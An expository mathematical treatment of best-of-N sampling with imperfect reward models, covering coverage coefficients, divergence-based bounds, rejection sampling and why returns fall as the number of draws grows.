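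The cap on the coefficient is essential because, without it, the highest-scoring distribution might consist of responses that the base model almost never gives, whose scores can be badly wrong. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) describes the same problem in offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns from a fixed record of past decisions and can't try new ones. Cautious methods there have guarantees that depend only on the comparator's coefficient, while the guarantee for methods that simply maximise the estimated reward depends on the largest coefficient of any candidate. The chi-squared rule of Huang and colleagues replaces the hard cap with a penalty and reaches the same order of regret.

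The Cauchy–Schwarz step also explains why chi-squared divergence pairs with squared error: the mean square of the density ratio is $C_\pi$, or one plus the divergence. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* argues that chi-squared divergence is special in measuring how well a reward model's accuracy carries over to another distribution, and that KL divergence lacks this property. Two comparators make the difference visible:

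| | Common group | Rare group |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's probability of the group | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Comparator's probability of the group | 1 | 0.1 |
| Error of the reward model within the group | 0.1 | 1 |
| Reward-model error $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Average error under the comparator | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Coverage coefficient | 100 | 101 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 4.6 | 0.6 |

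The reward model is perfect outside the group in each case, and the rare-group comparator otherwise behaves like the base model. The damage is the same and the coverage coefficients are nearly equal, but the KL divergences differ by a factor of almost eight.

Sriraman and Block attribute the pairing to duality, meaning that each way of averaging the error has a matching way of averaging the density ratio. For the mean absolute error, the matching quantity is the uniform coefficient $C_\infty$. Knowing the largest error on any response would remove the need for a coverage condition.

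### A worst case, not a forecast

That last possibility shows how much the bound leaves out. The earlier reward model that is off by exactly 0.01 everywhere has the same $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ as the one in the two-set construction, but its highest-scoring response is at most 0.02 worse than any comparator, even one with a coefficient of a million. The comparator also matters. A single draw does nearly as well as the previous section's rare-group comparator, whose coefficient is 101.

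A hidden bonus is more limited on tasks whose answers are simply right (reward 1) or wrong (reward 0). A wrong response that scores at least 0.5, or a correct one that scores less, has a squared error of at least 0.25. If the mean squared error is 0.0001, the base model produces such responses at most 0.04% of the time. If it also solves the problem 1% of the time, picking at random among responses that score at least 0.5 gives a wrong answer in at most about 4% of cases. The resulting shortfall of at most about 0.04 is below the 0.05 in the two-set construction, which relied on partial credit.

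A loss near 0.1 is still possible with right-or-wrong answers, but on a much harder problem. Suppose the base model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and the comparator once in 10, as in the right-hand column of the table. A reward model that scores every response zero then has an error of only 0.01, but it does not help find the correct responses.

Actual reward models can make less harmful errors than the theorem assumes. Huang and colleagues plotted the scores that four reward models gave to correct and incorrect responses to one school arithmetic problem. Under the best model, the highest-scoring response was correct, so best-of-N with enough draws would always choose correctly on that problem. They conclude that their assumptions may be too pessimistic in some cases. A single problem is little evidence of how often this happens, but it is enough to show that the bound doesn't predict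 the loss for a given model.

Sriraman and Block consider another measure of error, which is how often the reward model misjudges which of two base-model responses is better. They prefer this measure when success means winning comparisons, but they show that it guarantees nothing about expected true reward if rewards have no upper limit. Their construction also uses a set of responses with equal scores. The true reward is zero on a small part of the set, chosen to include as much of the selection rule's probability as possible, and some large number on the rest. Raising that number changes no ranking, so the measured error stays the same while the regret grows without limit. Squared error rules this out because a larger gap raises the error too.

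New information about the true reward does lower the limit. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) proves a related lower bound for choosing actions from recorded decisions. In that setting, the sample size is the number of observed rewards, so the unavoidable loss shrinks as the record grows. Drawing more responses and scoring them with the same reward model adds no such observations. Collecting more human labels and retraining the reward model would lower the limit, but only up to a point. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) separates the error of a learned reward into a part due to limited data and a part due to true rewards that the chosen class of models can't represent. It proves that, in the worst case, no learning method avoids either part, and more labels reduce only the part due to limited data.

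## How many samples must any selection rule draw?

If the base model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a batch of $N$ draws contains no correct solution with probability $0.99^N$. Even with a perfect scorer, a selection rule therefore needs 459 draws to have a 99% chance of success.

That figure is the maximum number of draws. A rule that stops at its first correct solution, or after 459 failures, draws about 99 responses on average.

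### Why the density ratio can't exceed N

Block and Polyanskiy's excess-mass limit applies to every comparator. It bounds how closely a selection rule's output distribution can match the comparator's, and it does not involve rewards. It holds even if the rule is randomized and has full knowledge of the comparator and the base model.

Let $A$ be any set of responses and $\hat\pi$ the distribution of the response that the rule returns. The returned response is in $A$ only if some draw is in $A$ and the rule picks that draw, so

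$$\hat\pi(A) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \Pr\left[y_j \in A \text{ and the rule picks } y_j\right] \;\le\; \sum_{j=1}^{N} \Pr\left[y_j \in A\right] = N\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(A).$$

This holds for every set, so no response can be more than $N$ times likelier under the rule than under the base model. Now take $A$ to be the responses whose density ratio under the comparator is above $N$. The total variation distance is at least the difference between the two distributions on this one set:

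$$\text{TV}(\pi^*, \hat\pi) \;\ge\; \pi^*(A) - \hat\pi(A) \;\ge\; \pi^*(A) - N\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(A) = E_N.$$

The last equality is the definition of excess mass. Sriraman and Block show that some distribution with a density ratio of at most $N$ lies at exactly this distance. One can construct it by lowering every ratio above $N$ to $N$ and spreading the removed probability over responses with ratios below $N$, without raising any ratio above $N$.

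A real rule with $N$ draws may not reach that distribution. With a 1% success rate, $E_{100}$ is zero, yet 100 draws contain no correct solution 37% of the time. The proof adds up the chances of success on each draw as if no batch contained two correct solutions, but some do, and the extra ones don't help. The resulting bound is usually too low by a logarithmic factor. In this example, reaching a distance of 0.01 takes 459 draws, while the bound from the excess mass is 99.

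The argument also applies to rules that stop based on the responses drawn so far. The chance of returning a response is at most the expected number of times it appears, which equals the average number of draws times its base probability (Wald's identity). The density ratio therefore can't exceed the average number of draws. The bound is exact here because always returning a correct solution requires a ratio of 100, and drawing until the first success takes 100 draws on average.

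In the earlier example with a rare group, a single draw comes within 0.01 of the comparator. To come within 0.001, the rule must return a rare response at least 0.9% of the time. The base model produces such a response once in a million draws, so the rule needs about 9,000 draws. The table gives the smallest distance that any rule can achieve in each example.

| Draws | Correct 1% of the time | Rare group |
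|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.0100 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.0099 |
| 459 | 0.0099 | 0.0095 |
| 9,041 | below $10^{-39}$ | 0.0010 |

In the rare-group example, the distance reaches exactly zero at about 10,050 draws. A batch of that size contains a rare response at least 1% of the time, so the rule can return one as often as the target distribution requires. In the other example, the distance never reaches zero, because a batch of any size could consist entirely of failures.

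For rewards between 0 and 1, the regret is at most the total variation distance. Giving reward 1 to the responses with a density ratio above $N$ and 0 to the rest makes the regret at least $E_N$. This lower bound is at least as strong as the bound of $\text{Cov}_{2N}/2$ that Chen and colleagues prove, because a response with a ratio of $2N$ or more has at least half of its comparator probability above the cap.

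With other rewards, a selection rule can earn a high reward without closely imitating the comparator. Imitating the earlier comparator, which always gives one particular proof, would take billions of draws. But if every valid proof has reward 1, seven draws from a base model that succeeds half the time give a 99% chance of drawing at least one valid proof. The limit on imitation therefore limits reward only when the samples miss the valuable responses.

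### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling, which John von Neumann described in 1951, shows that the limit on imitation is nearly achievable. Suppose no density ratio exceeds $M$. The rule goes through its draws in order, accepts a response $y$ with probability $w(y)/M$, and returns the first one it accepts. The chance that a given draw is $y$ and that the rule accepts it is

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \cdot \frac{w(y)}{M} = \frac{\pi^*(y)}{M}.$$

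Accepted responses therefore follow the comparator's distribution exactly, and each draw has a $1/M$ chance of acceptance. If the rule rejects all $N$ draws, which happens with probability $(1 - 1/M)^N \le e^{-N/M}$, it returns an arbitrary one.

The rule can be very wasteful if $M$ has to be as large as $C_\infty$. In the rare-group example, $M$ is 10,000, so the rule accepts a common response about once in 10,000 tries. It would discard thousands of good responses to represent the rare group in the right proportion.

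Block and Polyanskiy avoid the waste by truncating the ratio. They choose a smaller $M$, give up on responses whose ratio exceeds it, and run rejection sampling on the comparator restricted to the others. Giving up those responses moves the target by their total comparator probability, which Markov's inequality limits to $C/M$. With $M = 2C/\varepsilon$, this costs at most $\varepsilon/2$. The restricted comparator has a slightly higher maximum ratio, at most $M/(1 - \varepsilon/2)$, because its remaining probabilities must be scaled up to sum to 1. Hence

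$$N \ge \frac{2C}{\varepsilon\,(1 - \varepsilon/2)} \log\frac{2}{\varepsilon}$$

draws keep the chance of rejecting everything below $\varepsilon/2$ as well, and the total distance is at most $\varepsilon$.

For $C = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives about 6,300 draws, or 1,000 without the constants and the logarithm. The problem whose success rate is 1% has the same coefficient but needs only 230 draws. The formula gives a larger number because it has to cover every comparator with that coefficient, including those with a few very large ratios.

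Rejection sampling requires the comparator's probabilities, which a selection rule in practice doesn't have. With a perfect reward model, a selection rule doesn't need them, because best-of-N returns a response whose true reward is at least as high as that of any response rejection sampling would return from the same batch. Its regret is therefore also at most $\varepsilon$ after the same number of draws. Sriraman and Block use this comparison in their analysis of best-of-N. The comparison no longer holds once the scores are wrong, since the highest-scoring response may then be a bad one.

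### What a given divergence costs

The same proof works for a large family of divergences. An f-divergence is the base model's average of $f(w)$, where $f$ is a non-negative convex function and both $f$ and its slope $f'$ are zero at $w = 1$. If the comparator has divergence $D_f$, its probability of a ratio above $M$ is at most about $D_f/f'(M)$. Setting this equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving for $M$ gives the number of draws, up to constants and logarithms:

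$$N \approx (f')^{-1}\!\left(\frac{D_f(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

For the chi-squared divergence, $f(x) = (x-1)^2$. Its slope grows linearly, so the inverse of the slope does too, which gives the earlier estimate of $\chi^2/\varepsilon$ draws. For the KL divergence, $f(x) = x\log x - x + 1$ has slope $\log x$. The inverse of a logarithm is an exponential, so the estimate becomes $e^{\text{KL}/\varepsilon}$.

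Divergences whose slope never exceeds a fixed value, such as total variation, give no guarantee at any sample size. For example, a comparator might give 1% of its probability to responses that the base model never produces. Its total variation distance from the base model could be only 0.01, but drawing more samples would not reduce that gap.

The lower bounds come from a comparator and a base model with only two outcomes each (a pair of Bernoulli distributions). Fix $N$ and a distance $\varepsilon$ of at most one quarter. The base model produces the rare outcome with probability $\varepsilon/N$ and the comparator produces it with probability $2\varepsilon$. The density ratio there is $2N$, so

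$$E_N = 2\varepsilon - N \cdot \frac{\varepsilon}{N} = \varepsilon,$$

and no rule can get closer than $\varepsilon$ with $N$ draws. The chi-squared divergence of this pair is about $4\varepsilon N$. Turned around, a comparator with divergence $\chi^2$ can require about $\chi^2/(4\varepsilon)$ draws, which agrees with the upper bound apart from a constant and a logarithm.

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $N = 250$, the base model produces the rare outcome 0.04% of the time, the comparator produces it 20% of the time, and the coverage coefficient is about 100. After 250 draws, even the best rule returns the rare outcome less than 10% of the time. It needs 264 draws to come within 0.1 of the comparator's rate.

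For the KL divergence, the agreement is much looser than it looks, because the constants in those theorems are inside the exponential, so doubling one of them squares the number of draws. The pair with 0.04% and 20% has a KL divergence of about 1.06 nats. For this pair, the formula $e^{\text{KL}/\varepsilon}$ gives 42,000 draws, and halving the exponent gives 205. The true number is 264. The bounds do establish that the worst case grows exponentially in $\text{KL}/\varepsilon$.

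The two-outcome example changes with $N$, so it does not rule out the distance falling quickly for each fixed comparator once $N$ is large. Block and Polyanskiy also construct a single comparator and base model that stay difficult at every sufficiently large $N$. For the chi-squared divergence, the distance in that example falls no faster than $1/N^{1+\zeta}$, up to a constant, for any positive $\zeta$ fixed in advance.

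That small extra exponent can't be removed. The coverage coefficient $C$ is an average of density ratios, so if it is finite, the contribution from ratios above $N$ must shrink to zero as $N$ grows. This contribution is at least $N$ times the excess mass, so for any fixed comparator with finite $C$, the excess mass eventually falls faster than $1/N$.

### Bounds on reward

Sriraman and Block give a lower bound on draws that holds even when the reward model is identical to the true reward. A set of good responses has total probability $1/M$ under the base model. Good responses have reward 1 and all others have reward 0, and the comparator is the base model restricted to the good set. Every density ratio in that set is $M$, so the excess mass at $M$ is zero. They measure success by win rate against a fresh response from the base model. When a batch contains no good response, the rule's win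 rate is exactly one half below the comparator's. The loss in win rate is therefore at least

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right)^N.$$

Keeping this below 0.01 with $M = 100$ takes 390 draws. The expected true reward falls short by twice as much in this example, so keeping that shortfall below 0.01 takes 459 draws, as in the opening calculation.

They summarise the result as requiring about $M$ draws for any tolerated loss $\delta$ below one half. More exactly, the requirement is $M\log(1/(2\delta))$, which becomes small as $\delta$ approaches one half. At $M = 100$, a tolerated loss of 0.4 requires only 23 draws. Huang and colleagues use a similar example in which the comparator always gives the one correct response, which each draw produces with probability $1/C$. With fewer than $C/2$ draws, the sample contains that response less than half the time, so every rule fails more often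 than it succeeds.

In both examples, the comparator is hard to cover, and its coverage coefficient equals the number of draws required. Huang and colleagues also prove that a small coefficient doesn't guarantee that a few samples are enough. For a reward-model error $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ of at most one quarter and any $N$ up to about $1/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$, there is a case in which every rule has regret of order $1/N$, ignoring logarithms. The coefficient in these cases grows only as $\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}})$.

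The construction uses a series of quality levels. The base model reaches level $k$ or higher with probability $4^{-(k-1)}$, and the comparator does so with probability $2^{-(k-1)}$. The density ratio therefore doubles at each step up to a final level, then stays constant. With seven steps, enough for an error of 0.01, the largest ratio is 128 but the average ratio is about 3.3.

Suppose the rule has 32 draws and only responses at level 7 or above have any value. The comparator gives such a response once in 64 attempts and the base model once in 4,096. A batch of 32 draws contains one with probability at most $32/4{,}096$, or 1 in 128. If these responses have reward 1, the regret is at least

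$$\frac{1}{64} - \frac{1}{128} = \frac{1}{128} = \frac{1}{4N}.$$

Moving the valuable responses further up the ladder extends the argument to a larger sample budget. The comparator's reward gets smaller, but the rule still misses about half of it.

The proof by Huang and colleagues uses rewards near one half and a slightly inaccurate reward model, but the loss still comes from responses that the rule never draws. The reward model's error, $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$, sets the level of regret that more sampling can't remove. With an error of 0.01 and a coefficient near 3, that level is of order 0.01, while a rule with 10 draws can have regret of order 0.1. The regret from drawing too few samples falls to that level only after on the order of $1/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$, or 100, draws.

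### Is the factor of √C necessary?

The chi-squared rule achieves the best possible order of regret, $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\sqrt{C}$, with a number of draws of order $\sqrt{C}/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$. For $C = 100$ and an error of 0.01, that is 1,000 draws, compared with 100 for $1/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ alone. The $1/N$ bound can't show whether the extra factor of $\sqrt{C}$ is necessary, because $C$ is nearly constant in its examples. Huang and colleagues therefore claim only that the dependence on $1/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ is necessary.

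The two-outcome example from the previous section of the argument does show it, with a suitable choice of numbers. Let one response have reward 1 and every other response reward 0, and let the reward model be perfect, so that its error is certainly at most $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$. The base model gives the good response with probability $4\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2$ and the comparator gives it with probability $2\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\sqrt{C}$, which must be at most 1. Elsewhere the two distributions have the same proportions. The good response contributes

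$$\frac{\left(2\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\sqrt{C}\right)^2}{4\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2} = C$$

to the coverage coefficient, and everything else adds at most 1. A batch of $N$ draws contains the good response with probability at most $4\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2 N$, so

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; 2\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\sqrt{C} - 4\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2 N.$$

The right-hand side is at least $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\sqrt{C}$ when $N$ is at most $\sqrt{C}/(4\varepsilon_{\text{RM}})$. With the shared numbers, the probabilities are again 0.04% and 20%, and a rule needs 264 draws to reduce the regret to 0.1.

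A rule that promises regret of order $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\sqrt{C}$ in every case therefore needs a number of draws of order $\sqrt{C}/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$. The chi-squared rule's cost is the best possible in the worst case, up to constants and logarithms. (On easier problems it can be far too high. The problem with a 1% success rate needs only 230 draws for a regret of 0.1 when the scorer is perfect.)

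### Many prompts and a model to train

*Self-Improvement in Language Models*, by Huang and colleagues, gives an earlier lower bound for a harder task. The score is the base model's log-likelihood, so the best response to a prompt is the one the model is most likely to give. The aim is to train a new model that gives this response more than half the time, on all but a small share $\eta$ of prompts. Half is a natural threshold because, above it, choosing the most likely token at each step always produces the best response, if that response is unique.

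For a comparator that always gives the likeliest response $y^*$, the coverage coefficient on one prompt is $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^*)$. Let $C$ now be the average of this quantity over prompts, and let $\Pi$ be the set of models that the base model might be. For a suitable $\Pi$, any algorithm that draws the same number of responses for every prompt needs a total number of draws of at least order

$$\frac{C \log|\Pi|}{\eta^2 \left(1 + \log(C/\eta)\right)}.$$

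The factor $\log|\Pi|$ measures how much there is to learn. It has no counterpart in the bounds for a single prompt, where a rule has to pick a response but needn't generalise to new prompts.

A simple method nearly matches this bound. It draws a batch of responses for each prompt, keeps the most likely one, and trains the new model to imitate the kept responses. Since $C$ is an average, a share $\eta$ of the prompts can have coefficients as high as $C/\eta$, so the method draws about $C/\eta$ responses per prompt. It needs about $\log|\Pi|/\eta$ prompts, for a total of about $C\log|\Pi|/\eta^2$ responses. With $C = 100$ and $\eta = 0.01$, that is 10,000 responses per prompt and one million times $\log|\Pi|$ in total.

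Most of those draws go to prompts that don't need them. Huang and colleagues show that a version that adapts the number of draws to the prompt reduces $1/\eta^2$ to $1/\eta$, a hundredfold reduction in this example. Adapting is possible because the likelihoods indicate when to stop. If the likeliest response so far has probability $p$, a likelier one would almost certainly have appeared within a few multiples of $1/p$ draws, so the search can stop after that many. The lower bound assumes the same number of draws for every prompt, so it doesn't apply to this version.

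These are all lower bounds on the number of queries, and their proofs don't rely on any unproved hardness assumption. They would hold even if P equalled NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. By contrast, the NP-hardness of finding a model's most likely response rules out a fast general algorithm only if P and NP differ.

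## Why does best-of-N get worse with too many samples?

Extra draws bring best-of-N both good candidates and overrated ones, and Huang and colleagues capture the two effects in one bound. For rewards between 0 and 1 and any $N$ of at least order $C\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}})$, best-of-N satisfies

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \frac{C\,\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}})}{N} + \sqrt{N \cdot \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2},$$

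where $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor. The first term falls as $N$ grows and the second rises.

### Where the two terms come from

The proof relates best-of-N to the comparator through truncated rejection sampling on the same batch of draws. As before, truncating at a threshold $M$ adds a loss of at most $C/M$, and the sampler's chance of rejecting the whole batch shrinks exponentially in $N/M$. Setting $M$ to $N$ divided by a logarithm makes the loss from rejecting the whole batch negligible and turns the truncation loss into $C\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}})/N$, which is the loss from failing to draw a good response.

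Best-of-N returns a response that scores at least as high as the one the rejection sampler picks from the same batch. Comparing their true rewards instead of their scores requires two corrections. First, the reward model may underrate the rejection sampler's response. That response comes from a distribution close to the comparator's, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the average error is at most of order $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\sqrt{C}$. Second, the reward model may overrate the best-of-N response, whose distribution can be much further from the base model. Its density ratio can be as high as $N$, so its coverage coefficient is at most $N$, and by the same inequality the average error is at most $\sqrt{N \cdot \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2}$. Since $N$ is at least $C$, this limit is the larger of the two and gives the second term of the bound.

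With $C = 100$, an error of 0.01, and constants and logarithms dropped, the two terms are as follows.

| $N$ | $C/N$ | $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\sqrt{N}$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 464 | 0.215 | 0.215 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.316 | 0.42 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.01 |

The terms are equal at $N = (C/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}})^{2/3}$, or about 464, where each is about 0.215. Their sum is slightly lower at $N = 737$, but of the same order. The attainable regret is of order 0.1. At $N = 10{,}000$ the guarantee is empty, because regret can't exceed 1.

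In general, balancing the terms gives best-of-N regret of order $(C\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2)^{1/3}$, while the attainable order is $(C\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2)^{1/2}$. The ratio between the two grows as reward models improve. Cutting the error from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the attainable regret from 0.1 to 0.01, but the best-of-N regret only from 0.215 to 0.046.

### A trap for best-of-N

An upper bound that rises with $N$ doesn't prove that performance falls. Proving that requires an example in which best-of-N loses as much as the bound allows, and a simple one is easy to build.

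Fix $N$ and choose a set of responses, the trap, to which the base model gives probability $3/N$. The reward model scores every response outside the trap correctly, and all of them are equally good. It scores the trap responses very slightly higher, but they are actually worse by an amount $b$. The mean squared error is then $(3/N)\,b^2$, so a reward-model error of $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ allows

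$$b = \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\sqrt{N/3}.$$

A batch of $N$ draws contains no trap responses with probability $(1 - 3/N)^N$, which is at most $e^{-3}$, or about 5%. Best-of-N therefore returns a trap response more than 95% of the time. The comparator can be the base model restricted to responses outside the trap. Its coverage coefficient is barely above 1. Against this comparator, best-of-N has regret of at least $0.95\,b$, which grows as $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\sqrt{N}$.

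For $N = 1{,}000$ and an error of 0.01, the trap has a probability of 0.3% and $b$ is 0.18. If ordinary responses are worth 0.9, trap responses are worth about 0.72. A single draw from the base model returns an ordinary response 99.7% of the time, so 1,000 draws do much worse than one in this example.

The loss levels off if the trap stays the same. In this example, best-of-N loses about 0.05 with 100 draws, 0.17 with 1,000 and 0.18 with any larger number. The lower bound keeps growing because it uses a rarer trap for each larger $N$.

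However, one reward model can have traps of many sizes. Suppose there are seven, each a quarter as common as the one before and overrated by twice as much, with the overrating running from 1/64 to 1. Each then adds the same amount to the mean squared error. For a total error of 0.01, the commonest trap has a base probability of about 5.9% and the rarest about 0.0014%. Let rarer traps score slightly higher, so that best-of-N returns a response from the rarest trap in its batch. The average loss, compared with an ordinary response, is then:

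| $N$ | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.054 | 0.16 | 0.44 |

Here, best-of-N with a single reward model whose average error is small keeps getting worse as $N$ grows from 1 to 10,000, at a rate close to $\sqrt{N}$.

### Why no choice of N is good enough

Drawing fewer responses makes best-of-N less likely to draw bad responses that the reward model overrates, but also less likely to draw good ones. Huang and colleagues prove that no choice of $N$ avoids both problems in the worst case. For any $N$, there is a case with a nearly constant coverage coefficient in which best-of-N's regret is of order $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

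The proof uses the earlier ladder of quality levels. When $N$ is small, the valuable responses are at levels that a batch rarely reaches, so every rule has regret of order $1/N$. When $N$ is large, one level is a trap, with a base probability of at least $3/N$. The reward model ranks the levels below the trap in reverse, so batches that miss the trap don't offset the loss. The small-$N$ regret $1/N$ and the large-$N$ regret $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\sqrt{N}$ both equal $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^{2/3}$ at $N = \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^{-2/3}$. With an error of 0.01, the regret is about 0.046 at 22 draws. The same ladder has a coefficient of about 3.3, so the attainable regret is of order 0.018.

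The ladder doesn't show how the loss depends on $C$, but the two-outcome example from the last section does. Let the base model give the only valuable response with probability $C/(4N^2)$ and the comparator give it with probability $C/(2N)$. The coverage coefficient is about $C$. A batch of $N$ draws contains the valuable response with probability at most $C/(4N)$, so every rule has regret of at least $C/(4N)$. Together with the simple trap, this means that the worst-case regret of best-of-N is at least

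$$\max\left\{\frac{C}{4N},\; 0.55\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\sqrt{N}\right\} \;\ge\; 0.42\,\left(C\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2\right)^{1/3}.$$

This matches the upper bound apart from constants and a logarithm.

Because of their constants, these bounds don't prove that best-of-N is worse for the shared numbers, where the error is 0.01. The lower limit for best-of-N is 0.09, at $N = 275$, while the best guarantee derived earlier for a rule with unlimited draws was 0.14. At an error of 0.001, the bounds do prove it, because best-of-N can't guarantee less than about 0.020 and the other rule guarantees 0.014.

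Both arguments fix $N$ before choosing the problem. A single draw does almost perfectly on the trap example, and a very large batch does perfectly on the two-outcome example, where the reward model has no errors. The theorem therefore leaves open that some $N$ works well on each particular problem. It does rule out finding a good $N$ from the coverage coefficient and the reward-model error alone. (It also concerns expected true reward; Sriraman and Block prove that a tuned best-of-N is optimal for win rate.)

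### When the largest density ratio is moderate

Best-of-N has a much better guarantee when the uniform coverage coefficient $C_\infty$ is not too large. For any $N$ of at least $C_\infty$, Huang and colleagues show that its regret is at most of order

$$e^{-N/C_\infty} + \sqrt{N \cdot \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2}.$$

The second term is unchanged, but the first now falls exponentially in $N$ instead of as $1/N$. If no density ratio exceeds $C_\infty$, the rejection sampler in the proof can use $C_\infty$ as its threshold without giving up any responses, so it fails only when it rejects the whole batch.

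A batch size of $C_\infty\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}})$ is therefore enough to make the first term as small as $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$. The regret is then of order

$$\sqrt{C_\infty \cdot \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2 \cdot \log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}})}.$$

When $C_\infty$ is close to $C$, this matches the attainable order up to a logarithmic factor. If both coefficients are 100 and the error is 0.01, the batch size is 460 and the two terms are 0.01 and 0.21. If the general bound also keeps its logarithm, its two terms are equal at about 1,280 draws, at 0.36 each.

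Tasks graded only as right or wrong satisfy the condition because their natural comparator raises the probability of every correct response by the same factor. This makes $C_\infty$ equal to $C$.

Best-of-N can do better on these tasks than the theorem guarantees. As shown earlier, a reward model with an error of 0.01 can put at most 0.04% of responses on the wrong side of 0.5. Best-of-N succeeds whenever its batch contains at least one correct response and no misjudged ones. With 460 draws and a success rate of 1%, it fails at most about 18% of the time. With an error of 0.001, misjudged responses are a hundred times rarer, and 700 draws bring the failure rate below 0.4%. The general limit for that error is of order 1% and relies on partial credit. The batch size still needs tuning, because a much larger batch could include rare wrong responses with top scores.

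Huang and colleagues expect $C_\infty$ to be much larger than $C$ when evaluation checks the proof as well as the final answer. Whether it is seems to depend on how proofs are graded. If each proof is simply valid or invalid, the base model conditioned on a valid proof again has equal coefficients, though both are higher if valid proofs are rarer than correct answers. A large gap between the coefficients requires something like partial credit, so that the comparator can upweight excellent responses more than good ones.

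### One number with two jobs

Huang and colleagues trace the weakness of best-of-N to conflicting requirements on $N$. It must be large for the rule to search widely, but small to keep the rule close to the base model, because nothing else limits how far the rule moves.

A short calculation shows how weak the restraint is. Rank all possible responses by score and let $u$ be a response's percentile, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. If no two responses tie, the winner of a best-of-N batch has density $N u^{N-1}$ at percentile $u$, a formula that Khalaf and colleagues use in their analysis. This is also its density ratio to the base model, so the coverage coefficient of best-of-N's output is

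$$\int_0^1 \left(N u^{N-1}\right)^2 du = \frac{N^2}{2N-1} \approx \frac{N}{2}.$$

With 1,000 draws, the coefficient is about 500, and a reward-model error of 0.01 can grow to an average of 0.22 on the returned responses. Choosing less greedily among the same 1,000 responses, with an output coefficient of 100, would keep the average error to at most 0.1.

The coefficient doesn't depend on the values of the scores, because best-of-N uses only their order. Suppose every response scores between 0.80 and 0.81. Going from one sample to 1,000 can then raise the score by at most 0.01, but the coefficient still rises from 1 to about 500. Best-of-N is just as exposed to the reward model's errors as it would be if the best response scored far above the rest.

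Lowering $N$ reduces that exposure, but also the chance of drawing a rare good response. When $C_\infty$ is moderate, this tradeoff is mild because the search is nearly complete after a few multiples of $C_\infty$ draws. When the comparator depends on a few responses with very large density ratios, the search takes many more draws, and an $N$ large enough for it to succeed does almost nothing to limit the exposure.

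### Finding the turning point

In practice, one would like to increase $N$ until true reward stops rising. Khalaf and colleagues call this point the hacking threshold. Let $r(u)$ be the average true reward of responses at score percentile $u$. The expected true reward of best-of-N is then

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du,$$

and the threshold is where this stops increasing with $N$.

The threshold can differ greatly between prompts. Suppose the true reward equals the score percentile, except that a small fraction $q$ of responses at the very top are worthless. The integral becomes

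$$\frac{N}{N+1}\,(1-q)^{N+1},$$

which peaks near $N = 1/\sqrt{q}$. On one prompt, let the top 1% be worthless, and on another the top 0.01%.

| $N$ | Top 1% worthless | Top 0.01% worthless |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.98 |

True reward peaks at about 10 draws for the first prompt and about 100 for the second. Using 100 draws for both cuts the first prompt's true reward by more than half. At 10 draws, the first prompt's batch contains a worthless response only about 10% of the time, but the added risk from a larger batch already outweighs the remaining gains.

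The reward model's scores don't show this difference. Jain and colleagues point out that the best-of-$N$ response scores higher under the reward model than a fresh response from the base model with probability $N/(N+1)$. At 100 samples, that is about 99% on both prompts, and it keeps rising with more samples no matter how far the true reward has fallen.

For problems with right and wrong answers, Yano and colleagues define best-of-N's success rate separately for each problem, using one score distribution for correct responses and another for incorrect ones. Sampling without correctness labels shows only the mixture of the two, which doesn't reveal whether the highest-scoring responses are correct. A larger $N$ helps if they are and hurts if they aren't.

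We can tell from the scores how much further the score itself could rise. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) model scores between 0 and 1 by supposing that a response scores within $u$ of the maximum with probability $u^{1/\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ depends on the prompt. If $\kappa$ is 2, a tenth of all responses score at least 0.99, and going from 100 draws to 1,000 raises the expected top score by only 0.0002. If $\kappa$ is 0.5, one response in 10,000 scores that high, and the same increase in $N$ adds 0.06. The term $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\sqrt{N}$ roughly triples in both cases. They conclude that selection should be aggressive for the second kind of prompt and cautious for the first. But this assumes that a higher score has some real value, which we can't confirm from the shape of the distribution.

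Khalaf and colleagues also offer a theorem that would make the search easier. According to the theorem, true reward either moves in one direction as $N$ grows or reverses exactly once. It can therefore rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall steadily. If the theorem always held, a clear decline would mean that the peak had passed.

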